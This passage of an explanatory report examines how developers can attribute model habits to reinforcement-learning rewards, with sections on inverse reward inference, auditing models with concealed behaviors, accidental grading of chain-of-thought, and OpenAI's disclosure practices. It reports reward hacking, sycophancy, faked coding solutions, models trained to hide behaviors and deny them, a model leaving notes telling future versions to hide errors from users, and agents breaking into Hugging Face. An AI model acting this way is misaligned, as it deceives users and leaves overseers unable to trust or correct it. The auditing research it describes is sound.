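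The log-ratio also includes changes that weren't caused by any reward on that prompt. If the reference model predates supervised fine-tuning, the log-ratio includes the effects of the fine-tuning data. For GPT-5.4, it would probably have shown an apparent reward for goblins in ordinary conversations, even though the Nerdy reward never scored those conversations. The log-ratio therefore gives a reward that would explain the model's behavior, which may differ from the reward the developer used.

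*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) compared log-ratio rewards with reward models that add a layer to produce a score. Although the two kinds can share the same data, training objective and underlying language model, the log-ratio rewards generalized worse, particularly to unfamiliar inputs, because they relied more on superficial cues from individual tokens. A researcher using them to look for a preference for flattery might instead find a preference for the word "excellent".

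### Inferring a reward from examples

Inverse reinforcement learning uses only examples of behavior to estimate a reward that would explain them. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested it on language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first used a known reward to train each model to be less toxic. Then they paired non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic ones from the original, and fitted a new reward that scored the non-toxic outputs higher.

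The recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic text with an accuracy of 84.15% for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. When the original training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model was about 50%, no better than guessing. Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to train new models. For the smaller size, the probability of a toxic response on one benchmark fell from 12.38% to 6.15%, close to the 6.71% reached with the original reward.

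These results are weaker evidence that the method can discover an unknown objective, because the researchers already knew that the reward concerned toxicity and chose pairs that differed in it. If the original reward had also favored long sentences, a toxicity score would not have revealed that.

Many different rewards also fit the same behavior. Among 60 versions of the recovered reward for the smaller model, Joselowitz and colleagues highlight eight that classified text about equally well but scored it differently. Some mainly punished toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. They see this variety as a strength because it offers several interpretations, but it makes it harder for a developer to tell which incentive caused a problem. *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that infinitely many rewards can explain the same behavior, and tries to narrow them down by building failures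 into the estimate instead of treating all preference pairs equally.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate a probability distribution over possible rewards, which shows an auditor how uncertain the estimate is. They divide the data into five rounds and update the distribution after each. On a toxicity task with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the distribution narrowed steadily. They then trained new models on the distribution's average reward after each round. Training on the first round's average led to reward hacking, with the model avoiding toxic words by repeating itself, drifting off topic or stopping abruptly. Training on the averages from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did.

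A narrow distribution can still be wrong, because Bou and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, and more data will narrow the estimate of those weights even if an important feature is missing. The method also did less well on helpfulness, a vaguer goal, where the recovered reward picked the better of two responses 72.5% of the time with the 1-billion-parameter model and 72.9% with an 8-billion-parameter model.

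The examples also limit what a researcher can learn about the reward. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that a researcher who can't generate new behavior can't explore alternatives missing from the data. For example, a researcher who has only logs from a model that never flatters can't tell from them how its reward would have scored flattery.

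### With a reward model or preference data

A researcher who can query a reward model but doesn't know what it favors can build a simple imitation of it. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, wrote rewards from easily understood features and trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on them. Every 500 steps, they scored the models' answers to 805 prompts with a strong 34-billion-parameter reward model. If that model's scores kept rising along with the simple reward, they counted the imitation as a success.

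Rewarding length alone worked for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps, after which the strong model's scores fell. Multiplying length by a penalty for repetition made the decline smaller. With relevance to the question also included, the simple reward had a rank correlation of up to 0.86 with the strong model's scores. Rewarding relevance alone failed. The most reliable version used the combined formula for open-ended questions and rewarded similarity to a reference answer for questions with a definite answer.

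This experiment shows that long, relevant and varied answers are enough to raise the strong model's scores. But the model may be responding to something that usually accompanies those features, such as thoroughness, rather than to the features themselves. Stopping the trial at step 1,000 would have suggested that length mainly determined the reward model's scores.

Other methods try to produce the description automatically. *From Weights to Words* (2026) proposes expressing in natural language what a preference model has inferred, so that people can edit it. It cites earlier work by Movva and colleagues (2025) on learning readable descriptions of preference data. Developers can describe the data before training anything. With a good description of their data, for instance, Meta's developers might have anticipated the farewells.

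Some researchers study a model's internal activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks them into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *SparseRM* (2025) uses such features to predict preferences, and looks up short descriptions of the ten most prominent ones for TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. It links four of the ten to judging whether a statement is correct. The descriptions include "WRONG, untrue remarks" and "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling".

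Labels like these need further testing. A feature labeled as joking might respond to humor or to false statements in general, and a developer would have to edit some responses to find out which. Features that separate high-reward from low-reward answers can reflect mostly response length, as in the GRPO responses described earlier. A description of one reward model doesn't show what a blend rewards, because the other components can outweigh that model.

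### Auditing models with hidden behaviors

An auditing exercise tests whether investigators can find a behavior without knowing in advance what it is. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The paper contrasts this with another exercise, in which conversation alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

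Exercises with human teams are hard to repeat, because the participants know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent and built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for it to investigate. They gave each version one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. For each behavior, they trained two models on conversations that demonstrated it and two on documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess, and for half of them they used a stricter method that also penalized confessions.

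The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| A helper model that writes many openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
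| A helper model that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that gets the target to continue raw text | 58.0% |

The results in the last three rows depended on the helper. When the agent had to run the same techniques itself, it did no better than with ordinary conversation, partly because it often didn't use them. Tools that read a model's activations helped with some models, but the best results came from tools that needed only the model's text.

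Having the target write user messages worked partly because it exposed the training data. One behavior was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. When the target wrote as the user, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test. With this tool, the agent found the behavior in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models, but it rarely did so through ordinary conversation. A developer who has the training data can search it directly, as OpenAI did when it found references to goblins in the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5.

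The agent's success rate varied widely between models. Across all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that were trained on documents and then given the weaker training against confession, but in only 22.2% on models that were trained on conversations and given the stricter training. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Real side effects of a reward blend could be easier to find than the behaviors Sheshadri and colleagues implanted, because a model that became sycophantic by accident hasn't been trained to hide it, and the agent reliably found flattery through conversation. But the implanted behaviors came from narrow fine-tuning, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviors that emerge more diffusely may leave fewer traces. In their test, the agent also only had to name the behavior, not work out which part of training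 caused it.

### Behaviors that nobody has listed

Matched pairs, regressions and ablations measure only what a developer has chosen to measure. A developer who had never thought of goblins would not have written a matched pair about them, and an ablation would have revealed the goblins only if someone had read the outputs or counted unusual words. Logging gradients doesn't help either, because the logs identify a reward component rather than a behavior.

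To find candidate behaviors, a developer can have the trained model answer thousands of ordinary prompts, calculate each word's log-ratio against the reference model, and look at the words whose probability rose most. "Goblin" would very likely have been among them, but a slightly more confident tone might not show up, because it would change the probabilities of many common words only slightly. Automatic descriptions of reward models and preference data can suggest broader tendencies, and auditing agents can find behaviors that develop over several messages. With Petri's summaries, for instance, the agent detected deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 of 64 in ordinary conversation.

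An agent with good evidence can still fail to identify a model's behavior. When Sheshadri and colleagues' agent investigated models that faked programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder pointed to features about competitive programming, but the agent asked generic coding questions and didn't discover the faking. Other models became drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent reported it as sycophancy.

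## What records of the combined signal developers keep and disclose

To trace a model's habit back to a reward, a developer needs records from the training run, such as the score each reward component gave each response. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reviewed finished training runs and reported mistakes they found. Their accounts of these reviews don't describe any routine tracking of the total incentive that the rewards create, though either company may do this without disclosing it.

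### Four records of one change

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on a primary reward with a weight of 1. Within a group of rollouts, the reward scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. An update adds a predicted user rating with a weight of 0.5, which ranges from −1 (thumbs-down) to 1 (thumbs-up). The rating has a standard deviation of 0.60 and is uncorrelated with the primary reward. A flattering response scores 0.10 lower on the primary reward and 0.30 higher on the user rating than the same response without the flattery. With these invented numbers, four kinds of record would look like this.

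| Record | Before the update | After the update | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components and nominal weights | Primary 1 | Primary 1, user rating 0.5 | The blend has a new signal |
| Logged scores (standard deviation) | 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.60 | User ratings vary much more |
| Effective weights after normalization | 1 | 0.64 and 0.77 | The user rating now counts for more than the primary reward |
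| Net incentive for flattery | −0.10 | +0.05 | Training has started to favor flattery |

The list of reward weights is the easiest record to keep but also the easiest to misread. If the primary reward has twice the weight of a new one, for example, readers may wrongly conclude that it has twice the influence. For GPT-4o, such a list would show whether OpenAI lowered the weight on its primary reward and whether the reward based on thumbs ratings was new, but not whether a new reward had diluted an old one.

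A developer that logs each rollout's reward scores can later work out the rewards' effective weights, as long as the log identifies which rollouts the algorithm compared with each other. Average scores are not enough for this. The averages of two rewards can both rise throughout a run while flattering responses overtake plain ones, and the averages alone would not show that this had happened.

The net incentive is the only one of the four that refers to a behavior, so someone has to choose which behavior to measure. A developer who stores the responses and frozen copies of the reward models can make that choice even a year later, then score matched pairs with the original blend. For GPT-4o, OpenAI could have run the same test before launch to compare the old and new blends. If the company's diagnosis is right, the incentive to flatter should have been larger under the new blend, and may have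 changed from negative to positive.

### OpenAI's statements about its rewards

OpenAI must have some record of the weights it gives its reward signals, since a training run can't combine rewards without weights. In its longer post about GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that the set of reward signals "and their relative weighting" shapes how the finished model behaves. It said that when choosing signals it considers, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec, and whether users like them. It also said that it is always experimenting with new signals and that each one "has its quirks".

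The goblin audit is evidence that OpenAI could also obtain scores from individual rewards for training outputs. It may have stored the scores during training or recomputed them for the audit. OpenAI says the investigation produced new tools for auditing model behavior and fixing problems "at their root", but does not say whether researchers use them on every run or only when someone reports a problem.

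In September 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI published two documents about what it would record and disclose. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses unwanted behavior, and came with six reports of examples from the previous six months. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The ideal, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star", is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

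Several of the guidelines would help with attribution. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's Chinese news report on the post, describes a requirement to keep tamper-proof transcripts of all agent activity in reinforcement learning, evaluation and internal use. After a serious incident, researchers should look for the root cause with targeted ablations or by resampling responses, and OpenAI should publish the conclusions. A colleague has to write a dissenting report on each safety case, and each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* adds that developers should tune graders to penalize models that try to exploit their tests.

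Transcripts alone would not explain a case like GPT-4o's. An investigator could search them for flattery, but would also need the scores to find out why flattery was rewarded. OpenAI might store transcripts and scores together. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. That evidence concerns the model's conduct, which can look good while a reward is pushing it in a bad direction.

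### Graders that read the wrong text

A developer can know the weight of every reward signal and still be wrong about what a signal measures. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, discovered that some of their graders had been reading text the companies meant to hide from those graders.

The text was the model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before it answers. Developers read it to check whether a model intends to misbehave. If a grader also reads it and penalizes bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out and misbehave anyway.

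Anthropic accidentally trained against the model's chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4 was also affected, and the cause seems to have been confusion inside Anthropic about whether it wanted to avoid such training. Anthropic disclosed the three cases in a risk update, a system card and a pilot risk report. A reader's comment on Redwood's post quotes a passage that attributes the 8% to tasks involving graphical computer interfaces, office work, and some science and mathematics problems.

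Redwood thinks that a person who inspected 100 random examples of the exact text sent to the grader would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include at least one faulty episode is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. For an error in 0.01% of episodes, the chance is about 1%. Redwood also suggests an automatic test that changes the reasoning, leaves the rest of the response alone and checks whether the reward changes. This test uses the matched-pair method to check which text the grader receives, rather than which responses it scores higher.

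The same post praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping rewards away from its models' reasoning. OpenAI later built an automated system to scan its past runs and found the same mistake. According to *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI had shown graders the reasoning of GPT-5.4 Thinking, two mini models, and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less informative, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

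OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft before publication and added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis and says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the error would otherwise have caused. The remaining doubt is about weak effects. In OpenAI's comparison, graders that could see the reasoning disagreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two graders without access disagreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. If that background disagreement is around 3%, the comparison wouldn't detect a 1% effect.

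Redwood describes a harmful case that would fit the public evidence. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's rollouts. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those and lost reward for it, that would be 15 rollouts per million. (The review gives 150, but 1.5% × 0.1% is 0.0015%.) A run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, with 5.3 million rollouts, would contain about 80 of them, which may be too few to teach the model anything. OpenAI's run may have been far larger. The company withheld the run's size as commercially sensitive, and Redwood calls this the most important fact missing from the post.

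Redwood also asks for a number that would be useful well beyond this incident:

share of reward explained = average difference in reward with and without access to the reasoning / standard deviation of the reward

A developer can calculate the same ratio for any behavior, not only for access to the reasoning. In the invented example, flattery raises the reward by 0.05 after the update and the total has a standard deviation of 0.39, so dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of 0.13. The ratio doesn't depend on the reward's scale, so a developer could compare it across runs or disclose it without revealing any weights.

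### Meta and other developers

In these accounts, Meta has disclosed more about weights than OpenAI or Anthropic has, but only for its experiment with Love reactions. The published cases come from these three companies, so they don't show what Google DeepMind or xAI records internally.

### What outsiders can see

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, after Anthropic had announced a similar plan. On November 16, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors will receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on their task.

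Apollo's assessment comes closest to an inspection of reward signals. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess, among other claims, that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they will see relevant code and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the available reasoning and rewards. If "rewards" means only the total for each rollout, Apollo could find that subversive behavior scored well, but it would need the score of each component to find which one was responsible.

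OpenAI can withhold material from the outside evaluators for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but it has agreed not to hide findings merely because they are unfavorable. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms under which Apollo will publish a report on training incentives and may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. METR will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and will have access to training rollouts and monitoring records. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyze models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

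Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Slack access matters because employees had used a channel there to discuss GPT-4o's sycophancy. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

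Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR had asked in October for employee-level access to code and infrastructure, including training code. (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.) For now, outsiders can study some incentives in some training runs, and the stated topics are subversion and other misalignment. A habit of flattering users might go unexamined unless an assessor came across it by chance.

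Regulation could also lead developers to document their reward signals. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how the company's practices align with California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It draws on the company's existing framework for "the most serious risks", so the rewards behind a chatbot's tone are probably outside its scope. SB 53 is also mainly about catastrophic risk. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is more relevant because it requires providers of general-purpose models to document the training process and what the model is designed to optimize for. A regulator who requested that documentation could argue that it should list the reward components, but it would be much harder to argue that it should include scores for each component or the net incentive for a behavior.

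### Testing outputs or tracking inputs

Some evidence favors testing the finished model rather than examining its rewards. Users receive the model's answers, whatever produced them, and an evaluation for sycophancy would probably have caught the GPT-4o problem without any reward records. Reward details are also hard to interpret. When Liu and colleagues halved the weight on a length reward, the share of overlong answers hardly changed, so a regulator would have learned little from reading the reward weights. A model can also pick up habits from elsewhere. Redwood Research thinks that rewards for the final answer and fine-tuning on earlier models' outputs could easily matter more to a model's reasoning than the accidental grading did.

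Commercial sensitivity is also an obstacle, as OpenAI's refusal to reveal the scale of its training shows. It gives developers a reason not to publish reward details, but no reason to avoid keeping them or to withhold them from an auditor who has agreed to confidentiality.

The argument for tracking rewards starts from the fact that nobody can run a test until someone thinks of it. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI conceded that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and would sometimes lag behind what it learned from real use. Nobody had a test for goblins, for example. UA.News mentions another case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions advising future versions of itself to hide errors from users.

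Good test results may also become less informative as models improve. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* summarizes a July 2026 paper that found that production reinforcement learning makes models more inclined to seek reward. Visible misbehavior is declining in frontier models, and the paper's question is whether they are becoming aligned or just better at doing whatever they believe their grader rewards. A model that is just better at pleasing its grader could pass a test that resembles its training and behave differently elsewhere. A developer would need to know what the graders rewarded to predict where its behavior would differ.

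The accidental grading of reasoning is the strongest evidence for tracking. Tests on OpenAI's models showed no clear change, and outside experts who had examined the models' reasoning believed the company had avoided the mistake. A scan of the training runs revealed it. Output tests should still count for more in deciding whether to release a model, because a bad incentive that doesn't affect behavior harms nobody. But they can't show which reward caused a habit, and a developer who doesn't know may well train the next model on the same reward.

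### A proposal for a minimal record

The following is a proposal, and no developer is known to keep exactly this set. To let someone attribute a habit to a reward later, a developer would keep:

- a dated, frozen copy of each reward component, with its weight, the prompts it applied to, the exact text it received, and the normalization and KL settings;
- a random sample of complete groups of rollouts, with the text and every component's raw score;
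- effective weights for each type of prompt, calculated at regular intervals;
- scores for a fixed set of matched pairs, covering perhaps 50 behaviors, repeated whenever the blend changes;
- the origin of every fine-tuning example, including the model and training run that produced it.

The records have to include every response in a group because each response's advantage is calculated relative to the others. The last item covers habits such as mentioning goblins, which GPT-5.5 may have acquired partly through data from earlier models.

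Storing these records would be cheap. For a run with 5.3 million rollouts and ten reward components, the scores would take about 210 megabytes at four bytes each. The full text would take about 210 gigabytes if rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens, at roughly four bytes per token. Redwood guesses that GPT-5.4 Thinking's training might have involved ten trillion tokens. At the same four bytes per token, storing all of that text would take 40 terabytes, and a 1% sample would take 400 gigabytes.

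Scoring the matched pairs would add little computation. Fifty behaviors with 200 pairs each make 20,000 responses, and scoring them with ten components takes 200,000 evaluations. Scoring every rollout in the same run takes 53 million evaluations, so scoring the pairs would add less than 0.4% to that number each time.

Staff time would cost more. Redwood estimates that it would take a couple of person-weeks to build a process that would have caught most faulty environments before training, and that covers only one kind of error. Developers would also have to maintain software that can run frozen reward models years later. Stored rollouts may contain users' private conversations, so a developer would have to limit who can read them and for how long. A leak would also give competitors a detailed description of how the developer trains its models.

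Records can also be too large for people to read in full. Outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it. They warned that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", Mother Jones reports. A sample small enough for a few engineers to search by hand may therefore be more useful than a complete archive, though it would contain few examples of anything rare.
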